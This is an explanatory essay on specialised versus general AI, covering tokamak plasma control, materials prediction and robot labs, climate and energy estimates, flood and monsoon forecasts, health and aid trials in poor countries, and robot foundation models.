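Engineers usually calculate the currents for a tokamak's magnets in advance and add several controllers that each correct one quantity, such as the plasma's height. This works well, but they have to redo much of the design for every new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced those controllers with a single neural network. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which runs a tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

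The researchers first wrote a scoring rule that gave a plasma a higher score the closer it came to the shape, position and current they wanted. A program then learned by trial and error in a simulator which voltages scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. It ran 5,000 simulations in parallel, usually for one to three days. Each simulation used slightly different plasma properties, such as electrical resistance, because nobody can measure these exactly beforehand. The training produced a policy, a rule that turns measurements into actions, which the researchers moved to the real machine without further adjustment.

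The policy reads 34 wire loops and 38 probes that measure the magnetic field, along with the currents in 19 magnet coils, and then sets a voltage for each coil. It does this ten thousand times a second. It has only 50 millionths of a second for each calculation, far too little for a large language model, so the network has only about 266,000 parameters.

A conventional controller started each plasma and handed it over after about a tenth of a second. In the basic test, the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge was 0.75 centimetres, well within the goal of 2 centimetres. Other policies produced several unusual shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have done that too, but with far more preparation. The main benefit was therefore saving engineers' time, which matters a lot to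 researchers who want to compare many shapes.

### Avoiding a tear

A plasma held in the right position can still become unstable. In a tearing instability, the nested magnetic surfaces that hold the heat break apart, and the plasma may then collapse suddenly, which can damage a large machine. Higher pressure produces more fusion but usually makes tearing more likely.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a large American tokamak in San Diego. They already had a model that predicted the pressure and the risk of a tear 25 thousandths of a second ahead, so they used it as the training simulator. The controller could change the heating power and one aspect of the plasma's shape. Its reward depended on a risk limit, *k*:

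reward = pressure, if the predicted risk is below *k*

reward = *k* − predicted risk, otherwise

If *k* is 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 with a risk of 0.4 scores 2.3 points. If the pressure rises to 2.6 and the risk to 0.6, the score falls to −0.1, so the scoring strongly favours keeping the risk under the limit.

Under conventional control, one plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and collapsed half a second later. With *k* at 0.5 or 0.7, the AI controller kept the plasma going until the planned end of the test. With *k* at 0.2, it acted so cautiously that it cut the heating to the minimum the operators allowed, a limit its training had not included. When a tear became likely, it could not reduce the heating further, and the plasma failed. The experiment had only one run at each setting, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Seo and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

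Researchers at Princeton have since built a framework called PACMAN that lets several such models work together. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* reports that it worked in five experiments on DIII-D, measuring and acting about every 20 milliseconds. In one experiment, it predicted a tear in the plasma 200 milliseconds ahead and prevented it. PACMAN resolves conflicts between the models' instructions and applies fixed safety limits to their output, while people set the goals. Installing the first model took months, but the second took a couple of days. PACMAN is a small working example of the composite systems that Aguirre's Tool AI allows.

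### What fusion companies do with it

Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, has also tested a learned magnetic controller on DIII-D. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) report in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* that their better version kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target. Training took less than a day. The company said in NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* that a system ready for routine use was still several years away.

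The Chinese company ENN tested a learned controller on its tokamak, where 95 of 251 recent plasmas had collapsed, most often after drifting up or down. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the controller typically kept the plasma's height within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target. It was about as accurate as the company's ordinary controller and drove the magnets less hard. Matching that accuracy is useful, but it gives little reason to expect fewer collapses.

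The best-known partnership is between Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes software that simulates SPARC's plasma so that the company can test operating plans before switching the machine on. The partners are also investigating whether a learned controller could spread the exhaust heat so that it doesn't damage the wall. One of the search methods they mention, AlphaEvolve, uses general language models to write and improve programs, so a general model may help to design operating plans even if a narrow one controls the magnets. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, so Google DeepMind's optimism isn't independent.

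SPARC hasn't produced a plasma yet. In October 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) expected to have it fully running in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). By July 2026, the machine was about 80% complete and the company had no new date to give, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Only one machine has ever achieved net fusion energy, according to the company's own post, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). That machine, at the National Ignition Facility in California, uses lasers and doesn't confine plasma with magnets.

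### What plasma control leaves unsolved

Even with perfect control of the plasma, engineers would still have to invent most of a fusion power station. The US Department of Energy's fusion roadmap lists six areas of difficulty, according to Utility Dive, and only some of them concern the plasma.

The reactor wall is probably the hardest part. Fusing deuterium and tritium, the usual fuels, releases fast neutrons that knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal and gradually weaken it. Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, calls materials the most intractable obstacle. To learn how an alloy ages, researchers need to expose it to similar neutrons for a long time. The roadmap puts a purpose-built test facility five to ten years away, according to NucNet.

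Fuel is a problem because hardly any tritium exists in nature, and it is radioactive, so half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A power station would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has yet run a full-scale blanket that replaces all the tritium a plant burns.

The electricity also has to be cheap enough to sell. Tang, Noll and colleagues argue in *Nuclear energy* that the leading fusion designs are unlikely to become competitive because their costs will fall too slowly as companies build more of them. According to Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost*, they estimate a fall of 2% to 8% each time total capacity doubles, whereas investors and modellers had assumed 8% to 20%. If the fall is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is (1 − *r*)ⁿ times the original,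 so a small difference in *r* becomes a large difference in cost after many doublings.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | About 20 billion times |
| 8% | 8 | About 320 times |
| 20% | 3 | About 9 times |

At 2%, the cost would in practice never halve. Forecasts for a technology that nobody has yet sold are very uncertain, and a better design could change them. Plasma control might lower the cost by making plants more reliable, but it doesn't make the building or the magnets much cheaper.

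### Predicting crystals

Better materials would improve reactor walls, batteries and solar cells. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts new crystals. It proposes candidates, many made by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates the energy of each. Slower physics calculations check the most promising ones, and the network learns from the results. Over several rounds, the share of chosen candidates that passed the check rose from under 10% to more than 80%.

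A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known materials made from the same atoms has lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials already on record. About 380,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Researchers had previously known of roughly 48,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which is good evidence that its stability predictions are often right.

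A stable crystal isn't necessarily useful, and calculating its stability doesn't show how to make it. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a sample of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the compounds were trivial variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They thought the method had promise but that a compound with no demonstrated use shouldn't be called a "material".

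### The robot laboratory

The next step is to make the compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its software chose recipes using models trained on published research. Robots mixed the powders and heated them in furnaces, and an X-ray machine recorded a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged in the product. Other models analysed the pattern, and if the recipe had failed, the system tried another. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

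Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. Their main objection concerns disorder. A prediction might put iron and manganese atoms in separate, regular positions, but in a real furnace the two metals may share the same positions at random, which gives a different and often well-known material. The ordered and disordered materials can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software didn't distinguish them reliably. By the critics' count, about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known, disordered materials.

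Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. Running the robots for 17 days and making materials with them was an achievement. But the claim that attracted most attention was that the materials were new, and the critics seem to have the stronger case on that point. GNoME's predictions have the same weakness, because its calculations also assume that every atom has its own place.

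### The paper that MIT disowned

Neither project measured whether an AI tool makes a company's scientists more productive. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have measured this in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper he posted online in November 2024. The paper described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly introduced a materials-design tool to randomly chosen teams at different times.

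That design would have been unusually persuasive, because chance rather than enthusiasm would have decided who got the tool first. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company's new product prototypes rose by 17%. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because the best could tell which suggestions were worth testing. The paper also claimed that 82% of the scientists enjoyed their work less.

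Economists had very little evidence of this kind, so the paper spread quickly. Newspapers and scientific journals covered it, and two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly. People who expected AI to speed up research could now cite a specialised tool, a real company and a precise number.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have achieved such results. They couldn't resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. It asked the site hosting the paper to withdraw it and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* to stop considering it. The author had by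 then left MIT. The university cited student privacy and didn't publish its findings, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong.

None of the paper's figures should count as evidence, including those that suit critics of AI, such as the fall in job satisfaction. Its withdrawal removes what had looked like the best measurement of how materials tools benefit a company, but doesn't show that the tools are useless. The case for them now depends on evidence such as GNoME's list, which consists of predictions rather than products.

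### Two estimates of avoided emissions

Most of AI's near-term effect on the climate would come from much more routine applications. Software can adjust heating to the number of people in a building or plan shorter routes for lorries, and better weather forecasts help grid operators predict how much wind and solar power they will have.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, added up such savings in *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimated how much existing applications would save if they spread widely through industry, transport and buildings. In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) modelled how much AI might improve low-carbon products, and so speed up their adoption, in electricity generation, meat and dairy, and cars. This is a much broader way for AI to cut emissions.

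| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Saves energy through existing applications | Makes low-carbon products better and speeds up their adoption |
| Adoption assumed | Widespread, though current trends don't lead there | Faster than it would be without AI |
| Emissions avoided in 2035 | 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes, counting other greenhouse gases too |

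The IEA's total is about 5% of the energy-related emissions it expects in 2035. The total excludes scientific breakthroughs, and the agency warns that the real effect could be marginal if firms lack the data, skills or permission to use the software. People could also travel more or use more heating if these became cheaper.

In the higher estimate, electricity accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes, partly because the researchers think AI could raise the output of wind and solar plants by up to 20%. Cars add 0.5 to 0.6 billion. Meat and dairy add 0.9 to 3 billion, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from food. The top of that range depends on AI helping companies make meat alternatives good and cheap enough for a large share of consumers to switch. Models that design proteins could help improve the taste, but habit and farm policy also affect whether people switch.

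The IEA's figure is the better guide to what narrow tools could do, since it covers only existing applications, most of which are specialised. Neither estimate measures how much general agents would add to the savings.

### The electricity that AI uses

The savings have to be set against the electricity that AI uses. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity used. One terawatt-hour would supply nearly 100,000 American homes for a year. The research firm Gartner forecast that data centres' use would grow by 16% in 2025, to 448 terawatt-hours, from a lower 2024 figure than the IEA's. The same growth applied to the IEA's figure would give about 480 terawatt-hours.

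Only part of this is due to AI, because data centres also store files and run websites. Gartner attributed 93 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of its 2025 total, to servers built for AI, and expected that amount to more than quadruple by 2030.

The IEA estimates that generating electricity for data centres produced about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the time of its report, and that this could reach 300 to 500 million by 2035. Stern and colleagues allow for a larger increase, of 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes. In both studies the potential savings exceed these emissions, but they depend on millions of firms and households adopting something new, whereas the data centres are already running.

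A narrow-only policy might improve this balance. A plasma controller with 266,000 parameters uses almost no power, and the tools that adjust heating or plan routes are also small. The largest general models need far more computation, though large specialised systems such as Meta's advertising software also use a great deal. None of these estimates separates the electricity used by narrow systems from that used by general ones, so the size of the saving is unknown.

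### Would general agents remove the obstacles?

| Obstacle | Kind | What a general agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor walls and tritium | Technical | Propose designs and plan tests |
| Making and identifying new crystals | Technical | Run experiments and question odd results |
| Permits and grid connections | Legal and political | Prepare applications |
| Paying for the first plants | Capital | Reduce design costs |
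| Diets, heating and cars | Political and personal | Very little directly |

The case for agents is strongest in the technical rows. Experienced chemists caught the A-Lab's mistakes because they had a lot of knowledge that the software lacked. A general system with broad knowledge of chemistry might have detected that a "new" compound closely resembled a known one. Amodei expects powerful AI to improve clean energy and carbon removal by doing the research itself. But Amdahl's law applies here as it does to drug trials. Even if an agent could rank a thousand alloys in an afternoon, researchers would still have to wait for access to the neutron facility and then for the metal to age.

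Outside the laboratory, the delays are often longer. In *Electricity Grids and Secure Energy Transitions* (2023), the IEA found that at least 1,500 gigawatts of wind, solar and other renewable projects at an advanced stage were waiting for a grid connection. These technologies already work and companies want to build them, but new power lines often take 5 to 15 years to plan, approve and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for the renewable projects.

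A general assistant can draft an environmental assessment, and an agent could assemble a whole application, which would help where paperwork causes the delay. Opponents can use AI too. In November 2025 the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that uses AI to find grounds for objecting to a planning application and write the objection. Planners warned that such services could swamp local councils, whose officials have to consider every letter.

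## What can specialised tools do for poor countries?

Specialised AI already forecasts floods, predicts the start of the monsoon for farmers and identifies probable tuberculosis on X-rays. These uses matter most in poor countries, where fewer people have savings, insurance or a doctor nearby. They don't require a new power line or a ten-year drug trial, but the predictions are useful only if people act differently because of them.

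### From a forecast to a benefit

For a flood forecast to help a family, it has to be accurate and reach them in time, and they have to believe it. They must then be able to act on it, and what they do has to work. Suppose that a flood is about to hit 1,000 households, with these invented success rates:

| Step | Share that gets through | Households left |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast predicts the flood | 80% | 800 |
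| The warning arrives | 50% | 400 |
| The household believes it | 70% | 280 |
| The household acts on it | 60% | 168 |
| The action prevents a loss | 50% | 84 |

Every step works at least half the time, yet only 84 households benefit. A perfect forecast would raise that to 105, while getting the original warning to 90% of households would raise it to 151. The steps also affect one another, because people who have had several false alarms are less likely to believe the next warning. A perfect forecast would therefore help more than 21 extra households.

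### Google's flood forecasts

Hydrologists normally tune a flood model to each river using years of measurements. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, point out that only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and that richer countries tend to have far more public records. The team, mostly from Google, trained a single neural network on data from 5,680 gauges around the world. The network takes in the past year's weather, a week of weather forecasts and facts about the local geography, and predicts the river's flow for the next seven days. Because it uses the same learned relationships everywhere, it can make forecasts for rivers that nobody measures.

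The researchers tested it on gauges and years that they had left out of the training. They compared it with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood forecasting system, using a score that combines two quantities. Precision is the share of warnings that a flood follows, and recall is the share of floods that a warning precedes:

F1 score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For floods of a size that occurs every one to five years, the network's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or more so. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison, because its engineers had already tuned it on data from some of the test gauges.

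Five extra days are valuable, but the forecasts are still often wrong. For floods that occur about once in five years, the average score in South America was 0.21, up from 0.15 for GloFAS. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.21 would mean that about four in five warnings were false alarms and four in five floods came without a warning. The network also showed no clear advantage over GloFAS for yearly floods in Africa or for the rarer floods in Asia. Nearing and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that bringing poor countries' flood warnings up to rich countries' standards would save 23,000 lives a year, but that would require improving the whole warning system, not just the forecasts.

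According to Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*, Google's forecasts now cover more than 2 billion people in 150 countries. A Google Research page puts the number of people covered by the same service at 700 million, and distinguishes just over 100 countries with verified data from the rest. Both population figures are for people who live where a forecast exists, who are much easier to count than people who receive a warning.

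In March 2026 Google added flash floods in cities, which often happen far from any gauge, to its forecasts. Engineers used Gemini, Google's general model, to extract the places and dates of past floods from news reports, then trained a specialised network on the results (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*). The collection holds 2.6 million records, according to ITU's *Disaster risk knowledge*. In a manual check, 60% had both the place and the time right, and 82% were accurate enough to use. Google estimates that the network does about as well in many of the worst-affected countries as official American warnings do in America, where they catch 22% of flash floods on the same measure. Many African countries have too few independently recorded floods to check how well it works there. This narrow tool would have been much harder to build without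 a general model.

### Warnings and cash

A forecast on a website doesn't reach many farmers in Bihar, a poor state in northern India. Only about one in five people surveyed in flood-affected villages used a smartphone in 2019, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials on poverty. J-PAL is working with Google on a trial in 319 communities, which combines Google's alerts with local volunteers paid to pass them on.

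During the 2022 flood season, people in communities with the programme were 28% more likely to receive at least one alert, according to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*. Inland households were also 42.8% more likely to protect themselves before a flood. According to the researchers' account in PreventionWeb, the programme brought an extra 2.37 alerts, an increase of 290%, so people in communities without it received fewer than one on average. These are initial results, and they measure whether people received alerts and took precautions, not how much they lost in the floods.

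Poor households may believe a warning and still be unable to afford food or a boat. The World Food Programme has therefore begun to send money when a forecast crosses a set threshold. In July 2020 it sent 23,434 households in Bangladesh enough money for about two weeks of food, roughly five days before the river peaked. After an earlier flood, its cash had taken 100 days to arrive. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) found that recipients were more likely to buy food and move their animals to safety. They were also 62% less likely to report having gone a whole day without eating during the flood.

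The researchers didn't choose the recipients at random. They compared recipients with similar households that received nothing because they had no working account with the right mobile payment company. The study therefore measures the combined benefit of getting cash and getting it early.

To isolate the effect of timing, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive the same amount of cash either within days of the flood trigger or, in most cases, a month or more after the peak. A few weeks after the flood, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression and greater satisfaction with life. Once the other villages had their money too, the groups looked the same. The researchers found no significant effect on assets or earnings from work outside farming.

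Both programmes relied on GloFAS and national forecasts, so neither shows how much Google's greater accuracy is worth. In Nepal most of the early cash arrived after the flood had peaked, too late to help people prepare. The Xylom reported that the charity GiveDirectly planned a larger trial for 2026 to compare early cash, late cash, a warning alone and no help. That design could separate the value of the information from the value of the money.

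### When the monsoon will start

A farmer in the Indian state of Telangana has to decide how much land to plant before knowing when the monsoon will start. The monsoon brings 80% of the year's rainfall there, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. An early start makes the growing season longer, so extra seed and fertiliser are more likely to pay off, but they may be wasted if the rains come late.

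In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested a specialised forecast by randomly dividing 250 villages into a group that received it, a group that was offered insurance and a control group. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research about 40 days before the monsoon. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that the forecast would have been right about 73% of the time over the previous 50 years.

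How farmers responded to the forecast depended on when they had expected the rains. A forecast of 15 June is good news to a farmer who expected them on 25 June and bad news to one who expected them on 5 June. Farmers who got good news planted more land and spent more on inputs, and at least some of them earned higher profits from farming. An earlier version of *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* reports that those who got bad news planted substantially less land and cut some of their spending. Both groups benefited if the forecast was right, since a farmer can gain by not planting a crop that would have failed. An average across all farmers could hide these responses because they partly cancel out.

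This is some of the best evidence that a narrow tool helps poor people, because it traces a forecast's effects on both farmers' decisions and their profits.

In 2025 the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* explains that researchers compared several models and chose two specialised ones, Google's NeuralGCM and a system from the European weather centre that runs GloFAS. They blended these with India's historical rainfall records. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* reports that the blend correctly predicted the 20-day pause in that year's monsoon.

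Precision Development helped to deliver the forecasts, and the economist Michael Kremer, of the University of Chicago, told it that they were likely to generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar the government invested. Text messages are so cheap that this could be true even if the typical farmer gained only a few dollars. But the figure is a projection from people involved in the project, and the Telangana result may not apply here, because that trial used a different forecast. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of the farmers surveyed about an earlier round of messages found the information useful for planting, but farmers can find a message useful without earning more because of it.

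### Finding tuberculosis, and finding the poor

The other steps in the chain are often easier when a specialised tool advises an organisation instead of millions of households. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers when screening adults' chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Qin and colleagues (2021) had tested five such programs on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five beat the local radiologists. Clinics could have used any of them to halve the number of expensive laboratory tests while still catching at least 90% of cases. The programs did worse on people over 60 and on those who had previously had tuberculosis.

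In a randomised trial in Malawi by MacPherson and colleagues (2021), adults who came to a clinic with a cough received either the usual care or an HIV test and an X-ray read by software. The median time to start tuberculosis treatment was 11 days in the first group and one day in the second. Few of the patients had tuberculosis, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The trial also doesn't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of having an X-ray machine at all.

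In Togo, a specialised model helped the government decide who should get emergency cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. The country had no complete register of poor households. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) describes how researchers used satellite images to identify the poorest areas. They also surveyed thousands of people by phone about their living standards, and trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use. The government then sent money to the phones of those who appeared to be poorest.

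The model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other options, which mostly meant choosing whole districts. It made 9% to 35% more of these errors than a full register would have. The tool was therefore a good substitute for records that Togo lacked, but it could not reach people without phones. In a separate randomised trial, the cash improved food security and mental health. Researchers could not detect those improvements from phone data alone, which suggests that a model can rank people accurately by poverty and still miss changes in their lives.

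### Trials of general assistants

General assistants could be especially valuable where professionals are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. A village without a doctor, an accountant or an English teacher might get some help from one assistant with all three kinds of knowledge. Researchers have run randomised trials of this idea too, with mixed results.

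The most encouraging result came from Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluates a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. However, the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time and the teachers. Pupils who were already doing well gained most.

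In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did about 8% worse, apparently because the weaker ones asked for help with harder problems. Even when general advice is good, users still have to work out which parts apply to their own shop.

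The largest of the three trials was at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to a general OpenAI model and flags possible mistakes during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda, the county government and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. The results that drew attention were 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool (Devex, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*).

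Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether a later version of the tool, running on GPT-4o, improved patients' outcomes. In a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they gave it to 52 of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have a modest benefit, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

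The tool did improve the clinicians' notes, and experts more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Much of the potential benefit seems to have been lost in the next steps. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and rejected it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

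Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool might help more at a clinic with lower standards. Newer models may also give better advice, but that would help only if clinicians followed it.

### What narrowness contributes

| | Specialised tools | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The flood network trains in about ten hours on one chip | The model at Penda cost four cents per patient |
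| Language | Staff can translate a standard message once | The model has to understand whatever the user writes |
| Connectivity | A text message or a volunteer is often enough | Users usually need the internet |
| Evidence of accuracy | Strong for floods and tuberculosis | Harder to measure across so many kinds of question |
| Evidence that people gained | Good for long-range monsoon forecasts, mostly indirect for floods | Positive in Nigeria, no clear average gain in Kenya |

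Running costs differ little between the two kinds of system. At Penda, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which was more than the model cost to run. For both kinds, the larger expenses are the people and equipment used with them, such as teachers, volunteers and X-ray machines.

Narrow tools are easier to check. Researchers can compare a flood forecast with readings from thousands of river gauges before anyone relies on it. Agweyu and colleagues, by contrast, had trouble choosing a single outcome for judging a tool that advises on every illness. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Narrow tools also suit people with poor connections or low literacy, because their output can be as short as a date or the word "yes".

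Many of the other benefits come from public bodies. India's agriculture ministry already had a system for texting farmers, the World Food Programme had lists of vulnerable families, and Togo's government had money to give away. Public agencies also collected much of the weather and river data that the models were trained on. These agencies could distribute a general assistant too, as the Nigerian programme did through schools. A specialised tool without a public partner may reach few of the people it could help.

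A rule against general agents would leave all these services legal, because a person directed the work in each of the three trials of assistants. A stricter rule against general models could ban the assistants. A narrow tutor might replace the Nigerian one, as with other fixed courses. AI Consult would be harder to replace, because Penda's patients arrive with everything from fevers to skin complaints, but its benefit to patients remains unproven.

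## Do useful robots need general-purpose models?

Nearly all the robots that earn money today are narrow. General-purpose models matter mainly for jobs that vary too much to be worth programming, but in tests these models still fail far more often than most factories could accept.

### Two ways to run a robot arm

In a typical factory cell, a robot arm stands behind a fence and repeats one job. An engineer programs the positions it moves through, builds a fixture that holds every part in the same place, and matches the arm's timing to the conveyor. The arm can then weld the same seam thousands of times a day. If a part arrives upside down, a basic cell will stop or weld it anyway.

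A robot arm can do many kinds of work. The international standard, quoted in IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026), defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The same arm can weld car doors or stack boxes, but each new job needs a new program and usually a new fixture.

A vision-language-action model replaces the program with a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by Physical Intelligence, an American start-up. The company started with Gemma 3, a general model from Google already trained on text and images. It then trained the model on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, including failed attempts labelled as failures, and on videos of people.

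When someone asks the robot to clean a kitchen, a planning model picks the next step, such as opening the fridge. Another model can generate a picture of what the cameras should see once that step is done. The main model combines the step and the picture with the latest camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces the next 50 movements, about a second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer set based on more recent images, so it can adjust if an object slips.

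### The robots already at work

Factories worldwide were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China. IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59% of new robots handle materials or load machines, and 16% weld or solder.

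These counts don't separate robots by the software they run. But the best general models date from 2025 and 2026, so no more than a tiny fraction of the five million robots can be running them.

Robots outside factories are also mostly specialised. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026). Amazon has the largest known warehouse fleet, and announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Most of these robots carry shelves or carts. Amazon made the job easier by running many of them in areas with printed floor markers and no people walking through.

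### How well the general models work

Some of the highest success rates come from Physical Intelligence's own tests. In *π*0.6* (2025), the company let a general model practise each task on real robots while people corrected its worst mistakes and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. It then succeeded at least about 90% of the time at making a double espresso, folding T-shirts and shorts, and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The robot had 200 seconds for the espresso or a piece of clothing and 600 seconds for a box. It did worse on button-up shirts. Its best result was 97%, for folding one orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table, after 1,200 practice attempts.

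The later π0.7 model roughly matched those specialists without separate practice for each task. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had seen in training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. But its training data included recordings of earlier models, including the specialists, performing tasks. It did significantly worse without those recordings, so part of the general model's skill came from narrow ones.

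In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, while ten expert operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded about 81% of the time over roughly 30 attempts. The operators had never folded a shirt with those arms and had no chance to practise. Someone folding by hand would almost certainly have done better than both.

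In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its first Gemini Robotics model had an average success rate of 79% across six long tasks, such as packing a lunch box and folding an origami fox, after further training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task. For eight shorter tasks, the developers used at most 100 demonstrations each, and success rates passed 70% on seven. The next version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, added a separate general model to plan the steps of longer jobs.

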